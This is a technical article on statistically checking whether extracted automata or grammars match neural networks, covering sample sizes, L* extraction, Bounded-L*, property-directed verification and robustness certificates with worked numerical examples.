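Suppose verifiers test 1,000 explanations with delta set to 0.05. Of these, 900 are bad, with a disagreement rate just above 1%, and 100 match their networks exactly. All 100 exact ones pass, and so do about 45 of the bad ones, so about 31% of the explanations that pass are bad. If only 100 of the 1,000 had been bad, with the same delta, about 5 of them would pass along with the 900 exact ones, and only about 0.5% of the passing explanations would be bad.

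To calculate such a probability for a single explanation, the verifier needs a prior, a probability distribution over the disagreement rate before the test. A Beta(a, b) prior is convenient because n words without a disagreement turn it into Beta(a, b + n). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 299 words without a disagreement, it gives a probability of 0.99^300, or 4.9%, that the rate is above 1%. This is almost the same as delta, so the two are easy to confuse. Another common prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives only about 1.4%.

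Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that both of these priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is often absurd, so neither is neutral. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk of a serious reaction. A prior based on the older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%. Because a different prior would give a different answer, they recommend stating all the information behind the prior and reporting the full distribution.

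They also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. In one screening programme, a newborn was the first to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average rate implied by their prior and the data gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious bound had made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, with a uniform prior and 299 agreeing words, the chance that the next word disagrees is about 0.33%, a third of the 1% upper bound.

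A Beta prior gives zero probability to a disagreement rate of exactly zero, so with such a prior, no number of agreeing words can establish that an explanation is exactly right. In the example with 900 bad explanations, passing the test raises the probability of an exact match from 10% to 69%, but this assumes that every explanation is either exact or wrong on more than 1% of words. If the 900 had disagreement rates of 0.01% instead, about 97% of them would pass, and passing would barely change the probability of an exact match.

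### Why size does not enter the formula

The verifier checks only whether the two outputs agree on each random word, so the number of disagreements in a sample follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and p. A sample of 299 words is therefore enough for both a four-state DFA over two symbols and a grammar describing a large transformer over thousands of symbols. A larger network doesn't need more words, though it takes longer to run on each one.

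The verifier gives up any assurance about particular words. If all 4,194,304 binary words of length 22 are equally likely, a tolerance of 1% allows up to 41,943 counterexamples. With an alphabet of ten symbols instead of two, it allows up to 10^20. The counterexamples can also all share a pattern, as in the earlier example of an explanation that is wrong on every word of 50 or more symbols. Proving that there are no counterexamples requires further assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states, and the number of words needed then does depend on size.

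The formula also fails if the verifier uses the test words to build or choose the explanation. A list of the 299 words with the network's output for each would agree with the network on the entire sample, even if it disagreed with the network on every other word. The verifier has to test such an explanation on new words.

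## What changes when the explanation is revised after each disagreement?

When L* extracts an automaton from a network, the verifier usually tests several versions in turn and stops at the first one that passes, so each bad version could pass by luck. The 299-word test passes an explanation with a disagreement rate just above 1% about 5% of the time. If the verifier uses this test each time and L* would propose ten such versions in a row, the verifier wrongly accepts one of them about 40% of the time.

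### Dividing delta among the checks

Angluin dealt with this by making each check stricter than the last. The first check may pass a bad version with probability at most delta/2, the second with probability at most delta/4, and the i-th with probability at most delta/2^i. A single check with error probability d needs ln(1/d)/epsilon agreeing words, so setting d to delta/2^i gives

n(i) = (1/epsilon) × (ln(1/delta) + i ln 2),

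rounded up to a whole number.

Delta then limits the error of the whole run. Call a version bad if its true disagreement rate exceeds epsilon. L* can return a bad DFA only if some bad version passes its check. The verifier draws the words for the i-th check after L* has built the i-th version, so the bound for a single check applies, and a bad i-th version passes with probability less than delta/2^i. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events affect each other. The probability that any bad version passes is therefore less than

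delta/2 + delta/4 + delta/8 + … = delta.

The sum never exceeds delta, so the schedule doesn't depend on how many versions L* will produce. Da Silva and Yovine use this schedule to extract grammars from transformers, and *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) uses the same division of delta to learn sets of if-then rules.

With epsilon and delta both at 0.005, the first check needs 1,199 words, compared with 1,060 for a single explanation. Each later check needs about 139 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 2,446. Ten full checks would use about 18,200 words, but most extractions with ten checks need far fewer because a check can stop at its first disagreement. If the first nine versions are each wrong on 5% of words, each fails after about 20 words on average, and the whole extraction tests about 2,600 words.

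Delta can be divided among the checks in any other way, as long as the parts add up to no more than delta. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) draws (1/epsilon) × (i + ln(1/delta)) examples at the i-th check, which is equivalent to dividing the allowed error probability by e each time instead of by 2. This takes 3,060 examples at the tenth check and keeps the total error probability to about 0.58 × delta at most. A verifier who expects many checks can test fewer words by reducing the allowed error probability more slowly. If the i-th check is allowed 6 × delta/(π² × i²), the parts still add up to delta, and the hundredth check needs 3,002 words instead of 14,923.

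Dividing delta equally requires a limit on the number of checks. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) prove that if the smallest DFA for the target language has m states, L* makes at most m equivalence queries, because each query leads it to add at least one state. With m = 10, the verifier could allow delta/10 for each check and test 1,521 words each time. But the verifier rarely knows m, and if no DFA matches the network, no such m exists.

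### Why each check needs new words

The proof requires a new validation set for each check. Reusing one set would take less computation, but L* would then be correcting each version on the same words used to test it, and eventually a version would pass whether or not it matched the network on other words.

Suppose a network follows a simple rule on all but 10% of the binary words of length 22, and these exceptions show no pattern. A validation set of 299 words contains about 30 exceptions. A DFA can store any finite list of exceptions, so a learner that adds each counterexample to the list will match the network on the whole set after about 30 corrections. The corrected DFA is still wrong on almost exactly 10% of the 4.2 million words. Its chance of passing a check on 299 new words is about 2 in 100 trillion.

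A verifier can reuse one set of words if it is large enough to cover every DFA the learner might propose. With two symbols and at most ten states, there are no more than 10^20 × 2^10 possibilities, since each of the 20 transitions can lead to any of ten states and each state either accepts or rejects. Dividing delta equally among them requires a sample of 11,657 words when epsilon and delta are both 0.005. The learner can revise the DFA any number of times, provided the verifier set the maximum number of states beforehand. Drawing new words for each check usually takes fewer words in total, as in the ten-check extraction, which tested about 2,600.

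### When no DFA matches the network

If a network's language is not regular, meaning that no DFA recognises it, a correct equivalence query always returns another counterexample and L* never stops. Weiss and colleagues saw the start of such a sequence of counterexamples on networks trained on balanced brackets. Each DFA that L* proposed was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one.

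A sampled check can end the sequence of revisions. As the DFA handles deeper brackets, the words it gets wrong may become so rare that the sample contains none. The DFA that passes still has the PAC guarantee, because the proof does not require the network's language to be regular.

A DFA within the tolerance always exists, because under any sampling distribution some finite set of words has a total probability above 1 − epsilon, and a DFA can store the network's output for each of them. That DFA may have too many states for anyone to read, and L* may not reach it in a reasonable time.

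Delta limits how often, out of all runs, a run ends by passing a bad DFA. If many runs never finish, the guarantee is weaker for those that do. For example, if delta is 0.05 and a time limit cuts off 80% of runs, up to a quarter of the DFAs that pass could be bad.

*Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* (Zuurmond, 2024) applied Angluin's schedule to LSTMs, a common type of RNN, with epsilon at 0.01 and delta at 0.05. For a network trained on palindromes, L* stopped at the 96th check, which used 6,954 words. For one trained on words of a's followed by the same number of b's, it stopped at the 31st, which used 2,449. Neither language is regular, and the DFAs generally classified shorter words correctly but rejected most longer ones. With epsilon at 0.0001 and delta at 0.01, L* did not stop within five minutes, which is unsurprising because even the first check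 then needs about 53,000 words.

Zuurmond attributes the missed counterexamples to the small number of test words. But a check with a 1% tolerance is supposed to pass a DFA whose remaining errors are rarer than that. The source of the words may matter more, because Zuurmond took them from the network's training data, where the network probably makes fewer mistakes than elsewhere. This would make it harder to notice when a DFA matches the intended language but not the network. For two of the regular languages, L* returned the correct DFA and missed the network's small mistakes.

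Different runs on the same network can also return different DFAs. Zuurmond ran L* 200 times on a network trained on words that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. In 119 runs, the DFA matched that language exactly. An earlier run had returned a DFA that went back to its start state after a wrong digit instead of rejecting the word for good. This mistake affected 24 of 8,928 test words, which was well within the tolerance.

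Zuurmond reports that the mistake never occurred after delta was lowered to 0.01. That change adds only 161 words to each check. If nearly all of the other 81 runs had contained the mistake, adding those words alone should still have left it in at least about a quarter of runs, so something else probably contributed.

### Limiting the number of states and the length of queries

Mayr and Yovine proposed a version of L* in 2018 that always stops. Bounded-L*, as they call it, limits the number of states in the DFA, the length of the words that L* asks the network about while filling its table, or both. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, a thesis that extends the 2018 paper, gives the steps:

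1. L* fills its table using membership queries. If a query exceeds the maximum length, the algorithm stops and returns the last DFA it proposed.
2. Otherwise, L* builds a new DFA, and the algorithm compares it with the network on n(i) new words. If they agree on every word, the algorithm returns the DFA.
3. If they disagree and the DFA has more states than the limit, the algorithm stops and returns the DFA anyway.
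4. If they disagree and the DFA is within the limit, L* adds the shortest counterexample from the sample to its table and goes back to step 1.

The algorithm tests each DFA before comparing its size with the limit, so it can return a DFA with more states than the limit allows.

A DFA that passes at step 2 has the usual guarantee. If a limit stops the run, the DFA has failed its last check, but the number of disagreements still gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate. Suppose k of the n words in that check disagreed. Mayr shows that if the true rate exceeds epsilon, the probability of exactly k disagreements is less than

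C(n, k) × e^(−epsilon × (n − k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. A valid test needs the probability of k or fewer disagreements, but the same formula covers that as well. If at most k words disagree, then at least one group of n − k words agrees completely, and there are C(n, k) such groups to add up in a union bound. Setting the expression equal to delta and solving for the rate gives

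epsilon* = (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/delta)) / (n − k).

With epsilon and delta both at 0.05, the fifth check uses 130 words. If the network and the explanation disagree on three of them and a limit then stops the run, the tolerance epsilon* is 12.4%. Mayr also calculates the error probability for the original tolerance of 5%, but the formula gives about 625, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1.

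The Clopper-Pearson method gives a one-sided upper bound of 5.9% for the same sample, so Mayr's formula is very cautious. But both bounds use all of delta for the final check, although the run could have ended at an earlier check. Using delta/2^5 makes the guarantee cover the whole run and raises the bounds to 15.2% for Mayr's formula and 9.3% for Clopper-Pearson.

### What Bounded-L* extracted from five networks

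Mayr tested the algorithm on LSTMs trained on data from known automata. Epsilon and delta were both 0.05, except for the first network, where Mayr tried various values.

| What the LSTM was trained on | LSTM's error on that task | Limit | Different DFAs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in a, and the empty word | 0% | Never reached | 1, with 2 states |
| A DFA published by Omlin and Giles | 42.96% | 10 states | 6, with 11 to 13 states |
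| The same DFA, with other training data | 33.46% | Query length 12 | 11, with 4 to 27 states |
| A protocol for resending lost messages | 24.73% | Query length 5 | 2, with 2 and 4 states |
| Valid sessions in an online shop | 0.00625% | 10 states and query length 16 | 6, with 3 to 13 states |

All 100 runs on the first network passed their checks and returned the correct DFA. Mayr notes that this rarely happens in practice, because trained networks seldom fit their task perfectly.

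The two networks trained on Omlin and Giles's DFA had learnt it badly, and all 20 runs on each network reached the limit. None of the DFAs extracted from the network with a 42.96% error had passed the final check, but they disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of random test words, so they described it closely despite its poor performance on the task. Every DFA extracted from the other network had a disagreement rate above 5%. The measured rates never exceeded epsilon* for either network, as expected from such a cautious bound.

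For the message protocol, every run that returned the two-state DFA had reached the limit, while almost every run that returned the four-state DFA had passed its check. In the few runs that reached the limit and returned the four-state DFA, the last sample was still large enough to give an epsilon* below 5%.

The variation between runs is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the network by reading the DFA. Runs on the same network produced DFAs with 4 to 27 states, depending on which counterexamples the samples contained. Mayr describes preliminary work by Diego Zuluaga and Kevin Chacón on other ways to choose the counterexample, but found no evidence that any worked better than taking the shortest.

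The online shop network made only one error on about 16,000 test words, but Mayr found a session that it wrongly accepts and most of the extracted DFAs correctly reject. In this session, a customer adds a product to the shopping cart, empties the cart and then buys its contents. The DFAs that reject it misdescribe the network, but they can still pass their checks, which have a tolerance of 5%. Comparing them with the network exposed a fault that affected at most one test word.

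## Can one property be certified without a full explanation?

A verifier may only need to know whether a network ever accepts a word that some rule forbids. For example, the owner of an online shop may want to check that the network never accepts a session in which a customer buys the contents of an empty cart. An explanation that matches the network on every word would be enough to check this, but a verifier can often do so without one.

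### Inclusion in a specification

A specification describes the words that the network may accept. Suppose it is a DFA, S, that accepts exactly those words. The network R satisfies the specification if S accepts every word that R accepts, written L(R) ⊆ L(S), where L denotes the set of accepted words. A violation is a word that R accepts and S rejects, and the violation rate is the probability of drawing one from the sampling distribution.

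This test is one-sided because words that R rejects and S accepts don't count against the network, so a network that rejects every word satisfies every specification. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues chose inclusion over equivalence in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) because a network's language is rarely regular. For instance, no DFA recognises valid XML, because tags can be nested to any depth. But a DFA can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it, and a network that accepts only valid XML will satisfy that specification.

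To check that the network accepts every word it should, the verifier can swap the network's two outputs and use a specification that forbids the required words.

A tolerance that is strict for one specification can be almost meaningless for another. Suppose the verifier draws binary words of length 22 uniformly, and the specification forbids twelve 0s in a row. A network that accepts every word violates this specification on only 0.15% of draws, so it passes a 299-word test about 65% of the time. The verifier can avoid this problem by drawing only forbidden words, using the path-counting method on S with its accepting and rejecting states swapped. If the network rejects all 299 words drawn this way, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the network accepts at most 1% of the forbidden words of that length.

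### Random testing and model checking

Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of checking whether a network meets a specification. The simplest, random testing, stops at the first violation and passes the network if a large enough sample contains none.

Another option is to extract a DFA from the network and compare it with S exactly, which is a simple form of model checking. The model checker runs both DFAs in parallel and tracks the pair of states they are in. There are finitely many pairs, so it can visit every reachable one and check whether the extracted DFA ever accepts while S rejects.

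The comparison is exact, but it applies to the extracted DFA. The network may have violations that the DFA lacks, and the DFA may accept a forbidden word that the network rejects. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found DFAs that wrongly accepted forbidden words when they studied a network trained on the behaviour of a car's cruise controller. Their specification allowed a brake event only after an acceleration event, with no other brake event between them. Seven of fifteen extractions finished in time, and five of the seven DFAs broke the rule. The network rejected every forbidden word that the model checker found in those five DFAs, and tests on two million random words for each DFA found no violation by the network either. All seven DFAs had more states than the limit allowed, so they were probably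 rough approximations.

### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues' own method, property-directed verification, doesn't wait for a finished DFA. It compares each DFA that L* proposes with the specification:

1. L* runs the network on the words in its table and proposes a DFA, H.
2. A model checker looks for a forbidden word that H accepts.
3. If there is one, the verifier runs the network on it. If the network accepts the word, it is a real violation and the search ends. If the network rejects it, H is wrong about this word, so L* adds it to the table and returns to step 1.
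4. If H accepts no forbidden words, the verifier draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If there is one, L* adds it to the table and returns to step 1. Otherwise, the network passes.

Suppose the specification forbids 000, but the network has learnt to reject only words with four 0s in a row. L* runs the network on the empty word, 0 and 1, and proposes the one-state DFA that accepts everything. The model checker finds that this DFA accepts 000. The verifier then runs the network on 000, and the network accepts it too. This fourth run reveals a violation, even though the DFA is a very poor explanation of the network.

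A network that passes has a violation rate of at most epsilon. Step 4 ensures that H accepts no forbidden words, so any violation is a word that the network accepts and H rejects, and the random check limits the probability of such words to epsilon. The paper's proof covers only the last random check, but its experiments use Angluin's schedule, which covers the whole run. L* may never stop, in which case the method doesn't either.

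### How the three methods compared

For their main experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with five symbols and up to 30 states, and trained an LSTM on each until it was more than 95% accurate on its training data. They made 138 specifications by turning some of each DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. Every specification therefore permits all the words the network was supposed to accept, so any violation is a mistake in what the network learnt.

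| Method | Average time | Specifications with a violation found | Average length of violation | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 21 s | 109 | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Extraction did badly because it approximates the network on all words, including those irrelevant to the specification. Its final DFAs had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

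The comparison with random testing is less clear. Random testing was slower largely because it used the oversized Hoeffding sample, and it found violations of at least 13 specifications for which the property-directed method found none. The property-directed method wasn't necessarily wrong if it passed those networks, because their violation rates may have been below the 0.05% tolerance. Its clearest advantage is that the violations it found were about a tenth as long as those from random testing, which makes them much easier to understand.

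The difference was smaller on seven networks trained to recognise contact sequences, which are chains of people who could have passed on an infection. The specification allowed any chain in which each person had met the next, regardless of when. The networks had an average accuracy of 99% on test data, but all three methods found violations in every network. Random testing took 0.48 seconds on average and the property-directed method 0.41, while extraction took nearly eleven minutes. The property-directed method always returned a chain of two people, so the user could see immediately which two people the network had wrongly treated as having met. Six of the seven violations from random testing had between two and seven people, and the other had 71.

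### From one violation to a family

A DFA can also show that a violation belongs to a pattern. In one network, Khmelnitsky and colleagues found the violation abcee. The symbols abce form a loop in the DFA they used to find it, so they ran the network on abcee, abceabcee and so on, up to 100 repetitions of the loop. All 100 words were violations.

They then automated the search with a program that, for each violation, runs H and S side by side and looks for loops that bring both DFAs back to the states they were in. Repeating such a loop changes neither DFA's output, so H still accepts the longer word and S still forbids it. The network's hidden state may not return to the same value, so the program inserts the loop up to 100 times and runs the network on each resulting word. It reports a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of these words are violations. It found one for 81 of the 109 violations.

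Random testing is unlikely to uncover such a pattern. With five equally likely symbols and a stopping probability of 0.1, abcee comes up about once in 53,000 draws and abceabcee about once in 50 million.

### Learning the violations themselves

In 2020, Mayr and colleagues proposed using L* to learn the set of violations instead of the network's language. They answer each membership query by running the network and the specification on the word, and they return yes if the network accepts it and the specification rejects it. L* then builds a DFA for the violations, using the same sampled checks as before.

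The specification can now be any grammar, program or network that gives an answer for each word, not only a DFA. No algorithm can decide in general whether a context-free grammar generates every word that a DFA accepts, so model checking is impossible for some specifications. Da Silva and Yovine's visibly pushdown grammars are an exception among nested languages, because inclusion between two of them is decidable.

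If the result is an empty DFA that passed its check, the violation rate is at most epsilon with confidence 1 minus delta. Random testing gives the same guarantee. Until L* finds a violation, its hypothesis is the DFA that rejects everything, and a random word disagrees with that DFA only if it is a violation. L* therefore helps find the first violation only by trying a few very short words. In the earlier example, a model checker would produce 000 as a candidate immediately, while this method has to sample random words until one is a violation.

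If the DFA accepts any word at all, the network violates the specification. L* creates an accepting state only after some membership query returns yes, and the word in that query is a real violation. The DFA is still only approximate, so if the violation rate is 0.5% and epsilon is 1%, most of the words it accepts could be harmless.

Mayr and colleagues' most informative case is a network used to classify logs from a distributed file system. Each log is a sequence of messages of 29 types. The network predicts each message from the ones before it, and the classifier labels a log as normal if the network gives the whole log a probability above 2 × 10^-7. On a test set of 33,600 logs, half of them anomalous, the classifier never labelled an anomalous log as normal.

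Mayr and colleagues then checked whether it ever labels a log as normal if the log contains any of 13 message types that were absent from the normal training logs. All ten runs found violations. With epsilon and delta at 0.01, the first violation appeared after 5.6 seconds on average, and producing the full DFA took about nine minutes. According to the DFA, a log could be labeled normal even with one of these messages among its first two. The threshold may be partly responsible, because a short log's probability is the product of only a few numbers and can stay above 2 × 10^-7 even if one message is very unlikely.

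The classifier passed a second check, that a log labelled normal never contains more than five messages of types 4 and 21 combined. The smaller of two sample sizes was 600 logs, and how strongly this result supports the property depends on the logs' length. If each random log had ten messages drawn uniformly from the 29 types, only about one in 56,000 would contain more than five of those two types. A classifier that labelled every log normal would then pass a check of 600 logs about 99% of the time.

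Repeated checks of the same network can also give different results. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on sequences with two kinds of balanced brackets, reaching 99.646% accuracy on held-out data. They checked it against the grammar five times with epsilon and delta at 0.005. One run found a violation. Judging by the reported times, the other four found none and finished within a few hundredths of a second. Those four results are consistent with a violation rate below 0.5%, but someone who saw only one of them might have concluded that the network followed the grammar exactly.

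### Robustness over a whole input distribution

Some properties depend on how the network's outputs compare with one another rather than with a fixed rule. For example, a classifier is locally robust at an input if changing that input by less than some distance never changes the output. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) extend this property from single inputs to a whole distribution of images.

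The method draws images independently and records two numbers for each. The first is the classifier's confidence in its chosen class. The second is the distance to the nearest image that the classifier puts in a different class, as estimated by an existing tool for checking local robustness. Each image thus becomes a point in a plane. If a user wants every image with at least 90% confidence to be robust up to a distance of 0.02, the violations are the points with at least 90% confidence and a distance below 0.02, which lie in a corner-shaped region of the plane.

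If the user fixed both thresholds in advance, the ordinary pass-or-fail test would be enough. With epsilon at 0.0001 and delta at 0.005, it takes 52,984 images. Blohm and colleagues want the user to be able to choose the thresholds after seeing the results, so their guarantee has to hold for every corner region at once. They use an epsilon-net, a finite set of points that includes at least one point from every region with probability epsilon or more. If the net has no point in some region, the probability of that region must be below epsilon. A random sample of s points is an epsilon-net with probability at least 1 minus delta if, apart from a negligible term,

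s ≥ 2 / (epsilon × ln 2) × (ln(1/delta) + d × ln(2s)).

For the same epsilon and delta, this gives 989,534 images, about 19 times as many as for a single pair of thresholds.

Here d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of regions is. It is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For corner regions, d is 2. It can't be higher because, with three points, any region that contains both the one with the greatest distance and the one with the lowest confidence must also contain the third. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, classes or weights, because the sample only has to cover regions of a plane. These numbers do affect how long each local check takes. Average times ranged from 0.2 minutes per run for a network with 39,000 parameters to about five hours for one with 9.5 million.

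If only 0.01% of images reached the chosen confidence, a violation rate of 0.01% could mean that all of them were violations. Blohm and colleagues therefore also use the sample to confirm that at least 1% of images reach it. Fewer than 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, of those images are then violations. The two steps together have a delta of 0.01.

Blohm and colleagues tested this in 230 runs on 40 image classifiers and compared the results with 10,000 new test images per dataset. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. With delta at 0.01, the guarantee itself should fail in only two or three of the 230 runs, although chance variation in the test results can add some apparent failures. Blohm and colleagues suggest that the sampled images, which were validation images with random noise added, sometimes differed from the test images.

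The guarantee is very sensitive to such differences. Let lambda be the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability under the sampling distribution and its probability under the real one. Blohm and colleagues prove that the bound of epsilon/0.01 then becomes (epsilon + lambda)/(0.01 − lambda). With lambda at 0.001, the 1% bound rises to 12%, and with lambda at 0.005 it exceeds 100%. Adding noise to images can easily push lambda above 0.005, so the 211 consistent runs are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

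The choice of local check also matters. One tool searches for a nearby image with a different class and can miss the nearest one, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Another computes a distance within which no such image exists, so any error underestimates robustness.

For short words, the verifier can make the local check exact by trying every one-symbol change. A binary word of length 22 has 22 such variants, so checking 299 random words and all their variants takes 6,877 runs of the network. If no variant changes the output, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of words of that length have a variant that changes it.

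### What "certified" means

In formal verification, a certificate normally rules out every violation. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) aim to certify that small changes to a single input, up to a set size, cannot alter the network's output. They use the network's weights to compute ranges that contain its hidden values under every allowed change. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, Lin and Hong split some of them and analyse the parts separately. When the analysis succeeds, it proves that no allowed change can alter the output.

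Passing a sampled check only bounds the violation rate, and infinitely many violations can fit within that bound. With five equally likely symbols and a stopping probability of 0.1, the words abcee, abceabcee and the longer words that continue this pattern have a combined probability of about 0.0019%. A network with no other violations is well within Khmelnitsky and colleagues' tolerance of 0.05%. A test of 15,202 words, enough for that tolerance, would include none of these words about 75% of the time.

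Failing a check is much more conclusive than passing one. Of 190 combinations of task, network and distance measure, *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* classes 142 as non-robust, 38 as robust and 10 as inconclusive. Each non-robust result comes with a modified input sequence that changes the network's own output. A robust result means that an extracted automaton was robust and had passed a sampled comparison with the network, with epsilon and delta both set to 0.05.

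A certificate can also be uninformative if the sampling distribution rarely produces the words it is about. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network robust around a known word if the probability of drawing a nearby word that the network misclassifies is below epsilon, which is 0.01 in their experiments. They define this probability using the distribution over all words. For a binary word of length 50, about 2.4 million words differ from it in at most five places. If the symbols are equally likely, these words have a combined probability of at most 1 in 65 billion, whatever the stopping probability, so a network that misclassified all of them would still count as robust. The two sampling methods in the same experiments avoid this problem by drawing test words only from those near the known word, so epsilon limits the share of nearby words that the network misclassifies.

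## Why can a wrong explanation agree on almost every random word?

Suppose a network recognises balanced brackets perfectly, and a verifier tests explanations of it on random words of 20 brackets, all equally likely. There are 1,048,576 such words, and only 16,796 of them are balanced. An explanation that rejects every word is wrong only on the balanced ones, so it agrees with the network on 98.40% of all words. A second explanation accepts exactly the balanced words whose brackets nest at most two deep. There are 512 of these, so it is wrong on the other 16,284 balanced words and agrees with the network on 98.45% of all words.

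Neither explanation helps someone who wants to know what the network accepts. At this length, the 299-word test with a 1% tolerance would fail both more than 99% of the time. But balanced words become rarer as words get longer, and at length 100 only 0.16% of words are balanced. "Reject everything" then passes the same test about 63% of the time. The test is working correctly, because a disagreement rate of 0.16% is well within the tolerance, but uniform sampling rarely picks the words that distinguish this network from one that rejects everything.

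### Agreement on each class, and Cohen's kappa

One remedy is to report the agreement rate separately for the words the network accepts and the words it rejects. An explanation that rejects every word then scores 0% on the accepted words and 100% on the rejected ones.

Cohen's kappa combines the two classes in a single number. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 for comparing two people who sort the same items into categories. The formula is

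kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the network and the explanation would agree if each accepted the same share of words as it does now, but independently of the other. For "reject everything", chance agreement is 98.40%, the same as the observed rate, so kappa is zero. For "balanced to depth 2", chance agreement is 98.35% and kappa is 0.06. An explanation that always agrees with the network has a kappa of 1.

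The table adds a third explanation, which accepts every word with as many opening as closing brackets.

| Explanation | Agreement on all words | On balanced words | On unbalanced words | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 98.40% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Balanced to depth 2 | 98.45% | 3.0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| Equal numbers of brackets | 83.98% | 100% | 83.7% | 0.14 |

The third explanation is the only one that describes something the network requires, and it has the lowest agreement rate and the highest kappa.

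Both measures still depend on which words the verifier draws. "Balanced to depth 2" agrees with the network on all balanced words of length 4, 38% of those of length 10 and 3.0% of those of length 20. Kappa also changes with the mix of classes. For "equal numbers of brackets", kappa is 0.14 on uniformly random words. It rises to 0.84 if half the test words are balanced and the other half are random unbalanced words. If the verifier instead makes the unbalanced half by swapping brackets in balanced words, kappa falls to zero, because swapping doesn't change the number of each bracket, so the explanation accepts every word.

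Uniform samples also contain too few accepted words to measure agreement on them accurately. A sample of 299 has about five balanced words, and collecting 299 balanced words takes about 18,700 draws. Drawing accepted words from the explanation itself would take fewer draws, but the explanation "reject everything" has no accepted words to draw.

### Moving a guarantee to other words

A guarantee for one distribution sometimes implies a weaker one for another. Let P be the distribution the verifier sampled from, Q the distribution of interest, and M the largest value of Q(w)/P(w) for any word w. The disagreement rate under Q is the sum of Q(w) over all counterexamples. Each Q(w) is at most M × P(w), so

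disagreement rate under Q ≤ M × disagreement rate under P.

Suppose an explanation agrees with the network on 2,000 words of length 20 drawn uniformly at random. By the rule of three, the disagreement rate is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. If the verifier cares only about balanced words, each has probability 1/16,796 instead of 1/1,048,576. The ratio M is therefore 62.4, and the bound rises to about 9.4%. We can't improve this bound without knowing more about the explanation, because a rate of 0.15% allows 1,572 counterexamples, and all of them could be balanced.

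The bound gets worse quickly when P rarely produces the words of interest. If the verifier stops with probability 0.1 before each symbol, M is 82 for uniform words of length 20, and the 0.15% becomes a bound of about 12%. For length 50, M is about 1,940 and the bound exceeds 100%. M is infinite if Q can produce a word that P never produces, so a sample of words of length 20 gives no bound for words of length 22.

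The correction that Blohm and colleagues use for image classifiers adds the difference between the two distributions to the bound. In the bracket example that difference is about 98 percentage points, so the correction would be useless. The ratio rule works better, but it requires the probability of every word under both distributions, which nobody knows for most real data.

A verifier interested in two distributions can sample from a mixture of them, tossing a coin for each word to decide whether to draw a uniform word or a balanced one. Every word is then at least half as likely as under either distribution alone, so M is at most 2. If the network and the explanation agree on all of 2,000 words drawn from the mixture, their disagreement rate is at most 0.30% under each distribution. Any feasible sample can still miss a disagreement that occurs on only one rare input.

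### Testing only well-formed words

Sampling only balanced words would show that the first two explanations in the table are wrong, but it would miss every unbalanced word that the network wrongly accepts. Experiments by da Silva and Yovine show how much such sampling can miss. Their first learner runs the network only on well-formed words and records all other words as rejected.

Da Silva and Yovine added a detector that runs the network on the ill-formed strings anyway. It logs the outputs but doesn't pass them to the learner, so the final grammar stays the same. On a bidirectional transformer that Matías Molinolo De Ferrari had trained on balanced brackets, the learner made 136 queries before returning the correct two-rule grammar. But 78 of those queries were for ill-formed strings, and the transformer accepted 33 of the 78.

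No sampled check could have alerted the learner to this. The learner tested its hypotheses on random trees, with epsilon and delta both at 0.05, but it treated the same automatic rejections as correct answers. The guarantee therefore applies to an imaginary network that rejects every ill-formed string. The evidence about well-formed words is also limited, because at most 58 of the 136 queries can have run the transformer on a well-formed word.

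The second learner, which uses the transformer's answers on ill-formed strings, made 13,594 queries. Of these, 12,001 were ill-formed strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. To fit this behaviour, the learner expanded its tree automaton from 2 states to 53. The grammar built from it had 259 rules, but most were duplicates or could never apply.

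The same transformer accepted 42% of the strings in one run and 79% in the other because each learner chose its own queries. The second learner adds accepted strings to its table, which leads it to query more strings like them. Different trees can also encode the same string, so the 9,535 acceptances may include repeats. Da Silva and Yovine point out that estimating the true rate would need a separate sampler that draws ill-formed strings from a fixed distribution.

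The paper's figure of 100% agreement for this transformer comes from comparing the two extracted grammars with each other, not with the transformer.

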